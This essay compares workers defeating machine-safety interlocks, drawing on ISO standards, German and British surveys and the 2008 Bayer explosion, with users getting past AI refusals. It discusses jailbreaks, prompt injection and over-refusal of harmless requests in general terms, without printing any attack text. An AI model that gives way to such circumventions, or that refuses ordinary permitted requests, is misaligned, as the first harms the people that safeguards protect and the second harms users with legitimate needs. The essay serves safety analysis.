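# What the defeat of industrial safety interlocks teaches about AI refusals

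## What interlocks and refusals are, and what it means to defeat them

A safety interlock is a device that keeps a machine from running while it could hurt someone. Factories, chemical plants and cars all have interlocks, which the people who work with them often disable. Developers of AI models have a similar problem, because they build models that refuse some requests and users look for ways past the refusals. Safety engineers have long studied why workers disable interlocks and what designers can do about it. Some of what they learned may help with AI models, but some probably won't, because machine designers rarely have to consider some of the kinds of people who try to get past refusals.

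### A lathe and its door switch

A metal-turning lathe holds a piece of metal in a fast-spinning clamp, called the chuck, while a cutting tool shapes it. Loose clothing that touches the chuck can wind around it and drag the wearer in. *OHS obligations*, guidance on these machines from the Australian state regulator WorkSafe Victoria, names entanglement as one of the most common causes of death and injury on them and recommends an interlocked guard over the chuck.

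The interlock is a simple switch that detects whether the guard is closed. While the guard is open, the switch keeps power from the motor, so the spindle cannot start. If the operator opens the guard in the middle of a cut, the machine stops. *Ten Tips for Safeguarding Your Shop's Metal Lathes (Lathe Safety Guide)*, from Rockford Systems, a company that sells machine guards, explains that moving a lathe's swinging shield aside cuts the power and the spindle quickly coasts down. The same switch can prevent accidents with the chuck key, the tool that tightens the clamp, which becomes a projectile if someone leaves it in place and starts the motor. WorkSafe Victoria suggests a key so long that the guard cannot close over it, so the lathe cannot start until the operator takes the key out. Many lathes have no such switch because, as a Rockford Systems reference sheet notes, US rules do not require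 one on chuck shields.

Defeating the interlock means getting the spindle to turn with the guard open. At an engineering firm in Rotherham, England, somebody had bypassed the interlocks on a computer-controlled lathe so that workers could move the guards aside while they set up a job. In May 2018 an employee leaned over the workpiece to adjust a screw. Other small screws on it caught his T-shirt, and the machine pulled him in. He needed an operation on his arm and 24 stitches in his lip, and the firm paid a £50,000 fine, according to SHP's *Engineering firm fined after worker suffered multiple injuries* (2021). The lathe still worked after the bypass, as machines usually do, because people who defeat an interlock want the machine to run.

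### How the standards define defeat

The usual definitions come from ISO 14119, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on interlocks. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other device meant to prevent "the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions", generally when a guard is not closed.

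ISO calls getting round an interlock "defeat in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The phrase covers any action, by hand or with "readily available objects", that disables or bypasses the interlock and that a designer could reasonably have foreseen. Someone then uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend, or without the protection it needs. These objects include ordinary workshop tools, everyday things such as coins and adhesive tape, and spare keys that nobody controls.

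Two features of this definition matter for the comparison with AI. It limits the designer's job to ordinary people with ordinary means, so it doesn't cover a saboteur with purpose-built equipment. It also leaves out motive, so a worker who defeats an interlock to clear a jam and one who does it out of impatience both meet the definition.

### Why guards come second

ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, places interlocks in the second of three steps that a machine designer takes to reduce risk. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012) reproduces the 2010 text, which still applies. The first step is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard through the features of the machine itself. For example, the designer can make a gap between moving parts too narrow for any part of the body to enter, or limit the force of a moving part so that it can't injure anyone.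 Where inherently safe design is impracticable or insufficient, the designer adds safeguards, such as fences and interlocked doors. The last step is to give users information, such as warnings, instructions and advice on training, which may not replace the first two steps.

The standard ranks safe design first because "experience has shown that even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated". The expected defeat of safeguards is therefore one reason for the ranking. But a designer cannot always remove the hazard. A lathe is dangerous because it rotates fast and powerfully, and it needs that same rotation to cut steel, so the designer has to rely on a guard.

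ISO 12100 also requires designers to estimate how much incentive people have to defeat a safeguard. Standards Malaysia lists several sources of that incentive: the safeguard slows production or interferes with something else the user wants to do, it is hard to use, or the user does not accept it as suitable. A draft revision from ISO (2025) adds the case where the safeguard "prevents a task or operation from being performed". The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that this draft failed its vote in October 2025 and that a further draft followed in 2026, so the addition is not yet in force.

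### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what a user asks or a filter blocks the exchange. Developers can produce refusals in several ways. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, describes tuning the model to avoid certain topics and filtering its output.

In the tuning approach, developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training adjusts the model's parameters until it declines requests of that kind. The same network that writes a recipe or a computer program also produces the refusal, without a separate component for refusing.

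A filter, by contrast, is a separate program. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, with one module before the model and another after it. If a user asks how to make explosives, the first module can reject the question before the model receives it. If the model still produces a harmful answer, the second can replace it with a stock reply. Developers can improve the model and the filter independently.

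Account limits depend more on who is asking than on how a single request is worded. A developer can suspend a user, or reserve some abilities for customers who have proved who they are and what they do.

Of these measures, the filter most resembles the switch on the lathe, because it is a separate device with one job. Under ISO 12100, designers should identify any safety function that is not separate from the machine's other functions, and a trained refusal is hardly separate from the rest of the model. For models that operate laboratory instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that requests beyond the permitted range fail before they reach the hardware, and that the physical interlocks stay in place. Written instructions can describe limits to the model but do not enforce them, because the model may misread or misapply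 them.

In the ISO 12100 hierarchy, all of these measures are safeguards. Training changes the model itself, but it does not count as inherently safe design because a user can often get the forbidden answer by rewording the question, which shows that the training has not removed the ability. An inherently safe design would be a model that never had the dangerous knowledge or skill. Notices such as the advice to see a doctor that accompanies a model's medical answers correspond to information for the user.

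Even a filter differs from a door switch, because it has to infer danger from words rather than respond to one physical fact, and the words may not contain the fact that matters. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) tested two filters on commands to industrial controllers, where the danger of a command can depend on the state of the machine. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands in the interlock group and 2 of 49 harmless commands. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of the interlock commands, but also 26 of the harmless ones. Its 12 correct flags are weak evidence that it can recognize dangerous commands, since neither filter had any information about the machine's state.

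Stopping is also a safer default for a lathe than for some AI systems, because a spindle at rest hurts nobody. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) points out that a model acting in the world, such as one driving a car, may not be safe if it simply refuses to act. The paper proposes guardrails that steer a risky action towards a safe one.

### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

Refusals can fail because users easily circumvent them or because the model refuses too much, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives an example of each.

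Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It is caused partly by how models learn to refuse. Suppose a training example asks for step-by-step help with breaking into a neighbour's house. Without the words about breaking in, it is an innocent request for step-by-step help with a neighbour's house. A model trained to refuse the full request can, in effect, learn to refuse the innocent wording too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such wording "refusal triggers" and reports that, in the model's internal representations, the harmless requests the model rejected lay closer to these triggers than the ones it accepted.

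Counting over-refusals is harder than defining them, because someone has to decide which requests were harmless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tests whether models refuse to help people evade unjust or absurd rules. Its grading instructions exclude every case that involves forgery, on the ground that a model has good reason to refuse forgery whatever the injustice, but keep cases of trespass and lock picking. Another team could reasonably exclude different cases and would then report a different rate. Some refusals are also only partial. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares users' reactions to replies ranging from flat refusal to partial compliance.

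A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse or set a filter to block. A universal jailbreak works for most forbidden requests. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the same kind of trick under the broader name of prompt injection, in which a user phrases a request in a way that overrides the safeguards.

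Jailbreaking a model is the closest equivalent to defeating an interlock, but the effects differ. A bypassed switch stays bypassed, and the next worker on the machine may not know about it. A jailbreak typed into a chat usually leaves the model unchanged for everyone else, but if the user posts the wording online, thousands of people can copy it, which they can't do with a bypassed switch.

### Earlier borrowings from machine safety

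Several papers apply ideas from machine safety and related fields to AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) applies the three steps of ISO 12100 to auditing systems that contain AI. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) builds a check on robot commands around the same standard's definitions of hazard and harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes the idea from accident research that organisations slide into danger while following their own rules, and applies it to AI developers. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) uses the history of cybersecurity to argue that patching jailbreaks one at a time leaves many similar attacks open.

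Machine-safety researchers study who defeats interlocks and why. None of these works takes up that question, and no author seems to have used interlocks to ask it about refusals. This comparison therefore appears to be a first attempt and should be treated with caution.

### Three people who get past a safeguard

What it means to defeat an interlock or a refusal depends heavily on whether the person doing it is a blocked user, an annoyed user or a malicious user.

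The blocked user has a legitimate task that the safeguard prevents. The classic case is setting up a machine, which can require a person to see or reach what a closed guard covers. The man in Rotherham was setting up a job, and so was a 65-year-old worker in Droitwich in January 2022 when a machine with defeated interlocks caught him. He was left paralysed from the chest down, according to Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, which prosecuted his employer. With an AI model, the blocked user might be a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal so they can keep a patient below it.

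A legitimate task does not make every way of doing it acceptable. Controls, Drives & Automation reported on a worker who was seriously injured while polishing a shaft with emery cloth in a running lathe. Someone had defeated the lathe's interlock. The shaft needed polishing, but the inspector said that nobody should ever polish that way on such a lathe, and that the guard would have prevented it. He also found that the company's risk assessment did not match how people worked on the shop floor. In a case like this, the guard should stay, and the blocked user needs another way to finish the job.

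The annoyed user could do the task with the safeguard in place but would rather not. In Okuma's *The Importance of Interlocks and Guarding*, an employee of the machine-tool maker recalls talking to operators about defeated interlocks. They commonly replied that there were too many safety devices to manage, or "it's my machine and I'll use it how I want!" Okuma responds that other people use the machine too, and some don't have thirty years of experience. The chatbot equivalent is someone who could provide the requested context but finds it quicker to paste in a jailbreak.

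A malicious user wants the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. Machine safety offers little guidance on such users, because a worker who defeats an interlock is usually among the people it protects and has every reason to avoid the injury. The ISO draft excludes illegal misuse from the scope of risk assessment, though it tells designers to consider cyber threats. AI developers cannot exclude malicious users, because models refuse questions about bombs largely on account of people who want to build one, and the victims would be other people.

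These users need different remedies. A blocked user needs a safe, sanctioned way to do the work, while an annoyed user may only need a safeguard that gets in the way less. A malicious user will exploit both remedies. For example, a poisoner can claim to be a nurse to use an exception made for nurses. Stopping malicious users therefore depends on how hard the safeguard is to defeat.

Blocked, annoyed and malicious users often behave the same way. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, describes children who rephrased their prompts to get past safeguards. Any of the three might do this, and the new wording alone would not show which of them had typed it. People can also change groups. The same review warns that repeated false alarms may lead people to stop trusting a safeguard or stop using it, so a user who is first blocked by a bad refusal may later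 go around good ones out of habit. The review found no study that tested a safeguard after users had a chance to adapt to it.

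## Surveys of defeated machine guards

Nobody has an exact count of defeated machine guards. Inspectors would have to visit thousands of firms and see the machines as people really use them, but a worker can often restore a guard before an inspector reaches it. Researchers have instead asked safety specialists for estimates, examined machines with defeated safeguards, and interviewed their operators. This work shows fairly clearly why people defeat safeguards, but much less clearly how often they do.

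### How common defeat is

The first large study came from Germany, where employers insure their workers through statutory accident funds that also inspect workplaces. Inspectors kept reporting serious accidents on machines with defeated safeguards, but the funds' statistics had no code for defeat. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the problem for HVBG, the funds' federation, in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006). The metalworking funds alone covered about 133,000 firms, too many for a full count, so the researchers gave a short questionnaire to inspectors and people on safety courses, and 940 completed it.

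In the survey reported in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), respondents said on average that people had permanently defeated 14.1% of safeguards and temporarily defeated 22.7%, or about 37% together. The standard deviations, 14.5 and 20 percentage points, were about as large as the averages. The combined figure was 38% among inspectors and 32% among the firms' safety engineers. The paper describes more than 1,000 safety experts taking part in the project, but about a third of the 940 respondents were other course participants, such as managers.

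*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by HVBG's successor, DGUV, is a newer survey that covers more of German industry. DGUV's research institute, IFA, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The average estimate was 39.6% for wood and metal firms and 22.4% for the chemical industry.

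Permanent defeat can last for years. In one British case, an experienced machinist nearly lost a finger while clearing metal shavings from a milling machine with a stick. Somebody had dismantled the machine's door switch at least two years earlier, according to *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings*. Operators don't reliably warn each other about a defeat. For the machines that Apfeld and colleagues examined, only 34% of the answers confirmed that the operator told coworkers about it.

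All the percentages for defeat are estimates by people who chose to answer. IFA recruited respondents at safety trade fairs and seminars, through trade journals and with advertisements on social media. People who fill in a survey about defeated safeguards may well have seen more of them than most people, which would push the estimates up. But workers hide defeat from safety officers, which would push the estimates down, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

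A safety officer at Audi told Apfeld and colleagues that his experience did not confirm such high rates of defeated guards. He may have been right about Audi, because estimates DGUV reports from the later survey put the share of machines with defeated guards at 23.1% in large firms and 37.1% in firms with fewer than 50 employees.

### Has defeat declined in metalworking?

The 37% figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking, while the 27.2% figure, from less than twenty years later, is a share of machines across many industries. We therefore can't conclude from them that defeat became less common.

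The share of machines with a defeated safeguard can be much larger than the share of safeguards defeated. Suppose a workshop has nine machines with three safeguards each, and workers have defeated nine of the 27 safeguards, or a third. If they defeated one on each machine, every machine is affected, but if they defeated all three on three machines, only a third of the machines are.

HVBG itself confused safeguards with machines. Its press release, which DGUV hosts, changed 37% of safeguards to "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". The "at least" would be right if every machine had the same number of safeguards, but the release also extended a finding about metalworking to all industry.

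The fairest comparison is with the later figure for wood and metal firms, which was 39.6% of machines. Defeat has fallen by about a third if the 37% of safeguards in the earlier study were spread over 60% of machines, but not at all if they were concentrated on 37% of machines. Neither survey has the data to determine which is the case. The later figure also includes woodworking, and the respondents differed, since the earlier survey included many inspectors, who gave higher estimates than safety engineers did.

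The best evidence for a decline comes from DGUV, which also asked people about it directly. Of those who answered, 57.3% thought that fewer machines had defeated safeguards than ten years earlier, 18.5% thought more did, and 24.2% saw no change. But these opinions cover all industries together, and nearly a quarter of the respondents had ten years' experience or less. The surveys do not show whether defeat has declined in metalworking.

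AI developers could make the same mistake with refusals. The share of requests a model refuses is different from the share of users who ever get a refusal, so developers can't substitute one for the other when tracking a trend.

### Which tasks and which safeguards

The surveys agree much more closely on when people defeat safeguards. In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often do so, 52.1% named set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. A closed guard often gets in the way of such work. The 2004 respondents also put fault clearance and set-up at the top.

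Apfeld and colleagues describe a computer-controlled milling machine, built in 2001, that a firm used to finish large moulds to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Before each job, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a starting point inside a recess in the mould, which he could not see well enough through the window in the closed door. The machine had a set-up mode for this sort of work, but it limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute. The cutter needed at least 5,000, or it would break when it touched the metal. The operator could therefore do the job only by defeating the door switch, which let the machine run at full speed with the door open.

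45.4% of DGUV's respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for protective devices, such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. These are shares of respondents and do not measure the proportion of safeguards that workers have defeated.

DGUV's explanation is that protective devices hinder work less than guards do. A light barrier doesn't block anyone's view, and it stops the machine only when something crosses the beam.

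Movable guards are also easy to defeat. Many have a switch on the machine's frame and a separate metal key, called an actuator, on the door. Closing the door pushes the actuator into the switch. A worker can unscrew the actuator from the door, or get a spare one, and leave it in the switch, so that the machine registers the door as closed even when it is open.

Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average on the machines that Apfeld and colleagues examined, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. Switch manufacturers admitted privately that they sold considerably more actuators than switches. Movable guards may therefore be defeated most often because they are annoying, because they are easy to defeat, or both, but the surveys cannot separate these explanations.

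### Blocked workers and annoyed workers

The second part of the HVBG study gives some idea of how many defeats come from blocked workers, who can't do the job with the safeguard in place, and how many from annoyed ones. Inspectors could fill in a long questionnaire about a machine when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. Apfeld and colleagues collected 202 completed questionnaires.

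On 100 of the 202 machines, workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic running, when the machine should need little help. Sixty of these machines had no safe way to make the manual interventions that the work required, so by this count most of the workers were blocked from working safely. The other 40 had a safe way, and workers had defeated their safeguards anyway. But elsewhere the same report puts the share of machines without a safe solution at only 30 to 40%, which would mean that most of the workers were annoyed by the safeguards rather than blocked. The report does not explain the discrepancy. On either figure, a large share of the defeats were on machines where people had no safe way to do their work.

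Among the 40 machines with a safe solution, the forms for computer-controlled lathes and milling machines often recorded that the safeguard slowed the work, and the forms for machining centres often recorded that it blocked the view. The researchers found the complaint about the view hard to understand, because coolant and flying metal hide the work even when the door is open.

A safe solution can also create new problems. Some machines have a special mode that lets workers watch the process with reduced protection, and Apfeld and colleagues report that workers often misuse it.

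Even workers who had a good reason to defeat a safeguard often left it defeated after the reason no longer applied. In 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic running, although they could usually have done so quickly. This may be partly because they saw little danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety engineers rated it at 4.23. The researchers suggest that people who work at a defeated machine for months without an accident come to believe it is safe.

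The operators' ratings need some caution because operators did not always give them. If an operator was unavailable, the inspector could guess the operator's views. Operators are listed as answering this part on only 70 of the 202 forms, and inspectors on 96. However, the researchers found no significant difference in ratings between forms completed with and without help from the firm's staff.

A bigger limitation is that the sample includes only machines with defeated safeguards. More than half of them dated from 1995 or later, and many carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. Safeguards on new machines are therefore defeated too, but the sample can't show whether this happens more often than on old ones, because nobody recorded the age of the machines whose safeguards were intact. Similarly, 27 accidents had happened on the 202 machines, but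 there is no comparison group to show how many would have happened anyway.

This literature contains no equivalent study of AI refusals. To run one, researchers could sample successful jailbreaks and determine how many of the users had a harmless purpose and whether the model had offered them another way to achieve it. They would also need a sample of users who were refused and did not try to get around the refusal.

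### Managers who know

Managers often know when someone in their firm has defeated a safeguard. In an IFA survey, 50.7% of respondents said a superior had known, and only 16.9% gave a clear no, according to DGUV.

DGUV treats these answers as a measure of whether managers tolerated defeat. Respondents estimated that defeat affected 33% of machines where managers tolerated it and 22.9% where they did not. Permanent defeat was almost twice as common where managers tolerated it, at 10.9% of machines against 5.7%. Among respondents whose managers tolerated defeat, 36.8% came from firms where it had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% of the other respondents. DGUV concludes that managers have a "huge influence" on safety.

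This may well be true, but the correlation doesn't prove it. The printed question was whether a superior was aware, so a "yes" could include a manager who didn't tolerate the bypassed switch and had it repaired the same day.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. The more safeguards workers defeat, the more likely a manager is to notice one. And when somebody loses a finger in a machine, the manager learns about the defeated switch from the investigation.

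A third factor, such as firm size, could also explain the link between managers' knowledge and accidents. In small firms, 59.1% of respondents reported that a manager knew, against 45% in large firms, and small firms also had more affected machines. The boss of a ten-person workshop sees most of what happens in it, and small firms are less likely to consider defeat when they buy machines. Some respondents were outside specialists who looked after several firms, so they were more likely than someone working in one firm to have come across both a manager who knew and an accident.

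Finally, the same person answered every question, so a respondent with a low opinion of a firm could have rated it poorly on all of them. A better study would count defeated safeguards in a group of firms, have managers at some of them crack down, and count again.

DGUV's breakdown by firm size also contains at least one mistake. It states that the 18.6% of respondents who found defeat acceptable, at least in exceptional cases, all came from firms with fewer than 50 employees, but only 14% of respondents came from firms that small.

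Other evidence confirms that firms commonly tolerate the defeat of guards, whatever the effects of that tolerance. In the cases Apfeld and colleagues examined, the firm tolerated defeat about 60% of the time and expected it of operators about 14% of the time. In 83% of cases, the answer given for operators was that defeat benefited the firm. A worker who bypasses a switch to meet a production target may reasonably think the boss would approve.

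Audi told the researchers that it did not punish workers who defeated safeguards, because it wanted to learn their reasons and fix the cause. Meissner, which makes tools for foundries, said it confiscated the devices its workers used, mostly home-made door contacts, and threatened repeat offenders with consequences under employment law. Neither firm supplied figures to show which approach works better. Apfeld and colleagues expected that, as long as a machine can run only with its safeguard defeated, countermeasures would merely change how people defeat it. If they are right, a crackdown would do more to stop workers who defeat safeguards out of annoyance than those who cannot run the machine otherwise.

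### What British machinists said

Surveys of safety specialists collect opinions about why other people defeat safeguards, but a small British study asked operators, supervisors and managers directly. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* summarises the research, which covered computer numerical control (CNC) machines, in which a computer program guides the cutting tool. All three groups felt that defeating interlocks was the norm, and they mentioned it most often in connection with setting up, testing new programs, removing metal shavings and smoothing rough edges. HSE warns that the findings may not hold for British engineering as a whole.

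The researchers sorted the causes into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing influences. These terms are common in health research, where predisposing influences are a person's knowledge and beliefs, enabling influences are the skills and means that make an action possible, and reinforcing influences are the rewards or penalties that follow it.

Details from the study fit this scheme well. In *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, Procter reports that experienced operators knew the hazards but believed they could avoid them by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. This belief would be a predisposing influence. Interlocks were easier to defeat on older machines and on manual machines with some computer control added, which would be an enabling influence. Operators saved time by defeating interlocks, and managers knowingly ignored the practice, both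 of which would reinforce the habit.

Each kind of influence in the scheme needs a different remedy. Training and warnings can change only what people know and believe. Some of the experienced operators thought warning signs were useful only for apprentices, because the messages were common sense. A switch that is harder to defeat removes the means of bypassing it but doesn't reduce the operator's desire to do so.

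Many of the operators' complaints were about the guard itself. Metal shavings scratched the clear panels until they were hard to see through, and some large or awkward workpieces did not fit behind the guard. Some people suspected that guards existed mainly to protect machine designers who wanted to claim compliance with the rules. Procter runs a company that makes guards, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that firms need better ones, but the German findings about visibility support him.

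### Seventy-two incentives, and no false trips

Researchers in Quebec have tried to list every incentive to defeat a safeguard. Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, collected 72 of them from earlier publications and built a spreadsheet around them, inspired by ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks. The incentives fall under ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or its safeguards, and the company's general climate. For example, a safeguard may block the light, or an employee may find risk exciting.

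A safety specialist who uses the tool first lists the activities that people carry out on a machine and the safeguards involved. For each safeguard, the specialist records whether somebody has defeated it and marks each incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant one. The spreadsheet then rates the probability of defeat:

- High, if somebody has defeated the safeguard and at least half of the incentives present have a significant effect.
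- Significant, if somebody has defeated it but fewer than half do.
- Moderate, if nobody has defeated it but at least one incentive exists.
- Low, if there is no foreseeable incentive.

A safeguard can receive the top two ratings only after somebody has defeated it, so the ratings are more useful for deciding which machine to fix first than for predicting defeat.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports a trial in four firms, where five safety specialists applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities. Haghighi gives a satisfaction level of 82%, which matches 18 favourable answers out of 22 from the firms. The score is encouraging, but it measures whether specialists liked the tool, not whether the tool reduced the defeat of safeguards.

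The published results cover 46 combinations of an activity and a safeguard, and in 20 of them somebody had defeated the safeguard. The specialists marked convenience as a reason in 18 of these 20 cases. In 17, they marked that the job required removing the safeguard because the machine had no suitable operating mode. Saving time, poor visibility, habit and a lack of commitment by management came up in 11 cases each. Convenience and necessity often appeared together.

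The specialists did not mark poor reliability of the safeguard (incentive 16 on the list) in any of the 46 combinations, whether or not anybody had defeated the safeguard. This incentive includes false alarms and false trips, which are shutdowns by a safety system when there is no danger. It was never marked even though many people regard false trips as a main reason for defeat. Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) lists false switch actuation and poor switch reliability among the common excuses.

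The HVBG study supports the same conclusion. Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about why people defeat safeguards and sorted 1,605 reasons into groups. The largest groups were saving time (353) and convenience (238). No group was specifically for false trips, although some could be among the 177 answers about poor ergonomics or the 20 under "other". The high figures for fault clearance mostly concern real faults, such as jams, so they are not evidence of false trips.

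False trips may still matter. The sample was only four firms, and safety specialists filled in the lists, though the researchers encouraged them to involve operators. Six of the 20 defeated safeguards were fixed guards, which normally have no switch that could trip by mistake. A working door switch also seldom trips by mistake, whereas AI filters have many more opportunities to be wrong because they have to infer danger.

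## The interlock bypassed before the 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion

An explosion killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). Surveys can show that workers defeat safeguards to get a job done, but this report traces a single defeat through to an accident. Operators had bypassed an interlock that would have kept a dangerous chemical out of a cold vessel. Some had done the same in earlier start-ups, apparently because the vessel's heater could not reach the temperature the interlock required.

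### What the interlock protected against

The plant made methomyl, an insecticide that Bayer also used to make another insecticide, Larvin. The process left waste solvent that contained up to about 22% methomyl. Before Bayer could burn this waste in the plant's boilers, it had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5%. It did so in a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel called the residue treater, where heat broke the methomyl down.

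Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and it decomposes faster as it gets hotter. To start safely, operators therefore had to fill part of the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before letting in any waste. The methomyl then decomposed soon after it arrived, and the solvent absorbed the heat. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate instead. Once a large amount began to decompose, its own heat would speed up the reaction until the cooling system could not keep up, which chemists call a runaway reaction.

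Interlocks kept the waste valve shut until the contents were hot enough, the pressure was low enough and the solvent was circulating. The Chemical Safety Board judged the temperature and circulation interlocks the most important protection against a build-up of methomyl. Both were bypassed on the night of the explosion.

### A heater five degrees short

The original design set the minimum solvent temperature at 85 °C, which was too cool to break down enough methomyl, so engineers raised it to 135 °C and added a heater. But more than one operator told the investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C, too low for the interlock to let the valve open. Some operators therefore bypassed the interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target. The decomposing chemicals supplied the remaining heat. These startups didn't cause an explosion,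 and operators got used to starting the vessel that way.

The evidence that the heater was undersized comes mostly from operators. In *Statements*, Bresland and Vorderbrueggen (2009), the Board's chairman and lead investigator, described the heater as undersized and said the company had known this for years without replacing it or analysing the risk. The final report is more cautious: it attributes the claim to operators and notes in its chart of causes that the heater's performance had degraded, so the heater may once have been adequate. If the operators were right, they were blocked workers, because they could not finish a normal start-up with the interlock active.

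The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2016) says staff overrode safety measures "in an apparent effort to speed up the heating process", which is a less sympathetic motive. Both explanations could be true, since people who bypass an interlock out of necessity may also like the time it saves. But the court was approving a settlement and summarising the government's evidence, so the operators' more specific explanation probably deserves more weight.

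The Board contradicted itself about whether managers knew. Bresland told Congress that the bypassing was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2009). In the Board's 2011 press release, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*, Vorderbrueggen also said that earlier bypasses had happened "with managers' knowledge". Yet the full report, released the same day, concluded that management was too far removed from the work to know that some operators bypassed the interlocks.

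These statements may refer to different managers. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer eliminated the first-line supervisors in each unit and gave more responsibility to teams of operators, so senior managers may have seen little of what happened in the control room. But the Board found that supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems during start-up. At least some people with authority over the interlocks must therefore have known that operators bypassed them. Similarly, half the respondents in the German survey said a superior had known about a defeated guard.

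### The restart

In the summer of 2008, Bayer shut down the methomyl unit to replace the corroded residue treater and install a new computer control system. Management set no deadline for the restart, but methomyl stocks were dwindling and worldwide demand for Larvin had risen. Many operators were working 60 to 70 hours a week. By the middle of the last week of August, the unit was making methomyl again, although engineers had not finished checking the controls and only one of the two centrifuges worked.

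A missing valve and a broken one had upset the mixture of solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of crystallizing. When workers opened the centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor wasn't producing methomyl. Laboratory samples of the liquid leaving the centrifuge showed methomyl at up to eight times the permitted concentration, but the staff did not review the results. The waste going to the residue treater eventually contained as much as 40% methomyl, nearly twice the usual amount.

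The dissolved methomyl also raised the liquid level in the centrifuge, which set off an alarm and stopped the machine. Operators attributed these stops to an electrical fault, bypassed the level interlock and ran the centrifuge by hand. But the liquid level really was high, which was a sign of trouble earlier in the process.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the waste valve to the residue treater by hand. The staff had skipped filling the vessel with solvent and heating it, so it was nearly empty. They could not later say who had decided to go ahead. The night shift did not tell the day shift that waste was entering the vessel, so nobody took the daily sample.

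At 6:14 p.m., with the vessel about 30% full and its contents at only 60 to 65 °C, a worker started the circulation pump. The temperature began to rise, and the control room operator believed the heater was working normally. In fact, a closed valve was keeping steam from the heater, and the heat came from the decomposing chemicals.

The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The vent pipe had often clogged, so the operator sent two colleagues to check it. The vessel exploded at 10:33 as they approached. Bresland and Vorderbrueggen named the dead as Barry Withrow, who died at the scene, and Bill Oxley, who died in a burn centre 41 days later.

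The fire burned for more than four hours, and the authorities advised over 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The accident could have been much worse, because a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet from the vessel. The 5,700-pound vessel flew in another direction, and a steel mesh shield protected the tank from smaller debris.

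### How much the bypass explains

The Board formally listed five causes: the failure to test the equipment before restarting, inadequate training on the new controls, equipment faults, the decision to feed in waste before filling and heating the vessel, and the excess methomyl in that waste. The list does not mention interlocks, but the Board's press release calls the override "a principal cause", and the full report attributes the runaway reaction directly to the bypass. The two accounts are compatible, because the interlocks existed to stop anyone from feeding waste into a cold vessel.

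The accident almost certainly would not have happened without the bypass. With the temperature interlock active, the operator could not have opened the valve at 4 a.m. The staff would have had to add solvent and heat it, and they would probably have discovered the closed steam valve when the temperature failed to rise.

But the bypass alone was not enough to cause the explosion. Operators had used it in earlier start-ups without an explosion, when the vessel already held hot solvent. The interlock also would not have prevented every accident, because it measured temperature and not methomyl concentration. Waste with 40% methomyl might have been dangerous even in a properly heated vessel.

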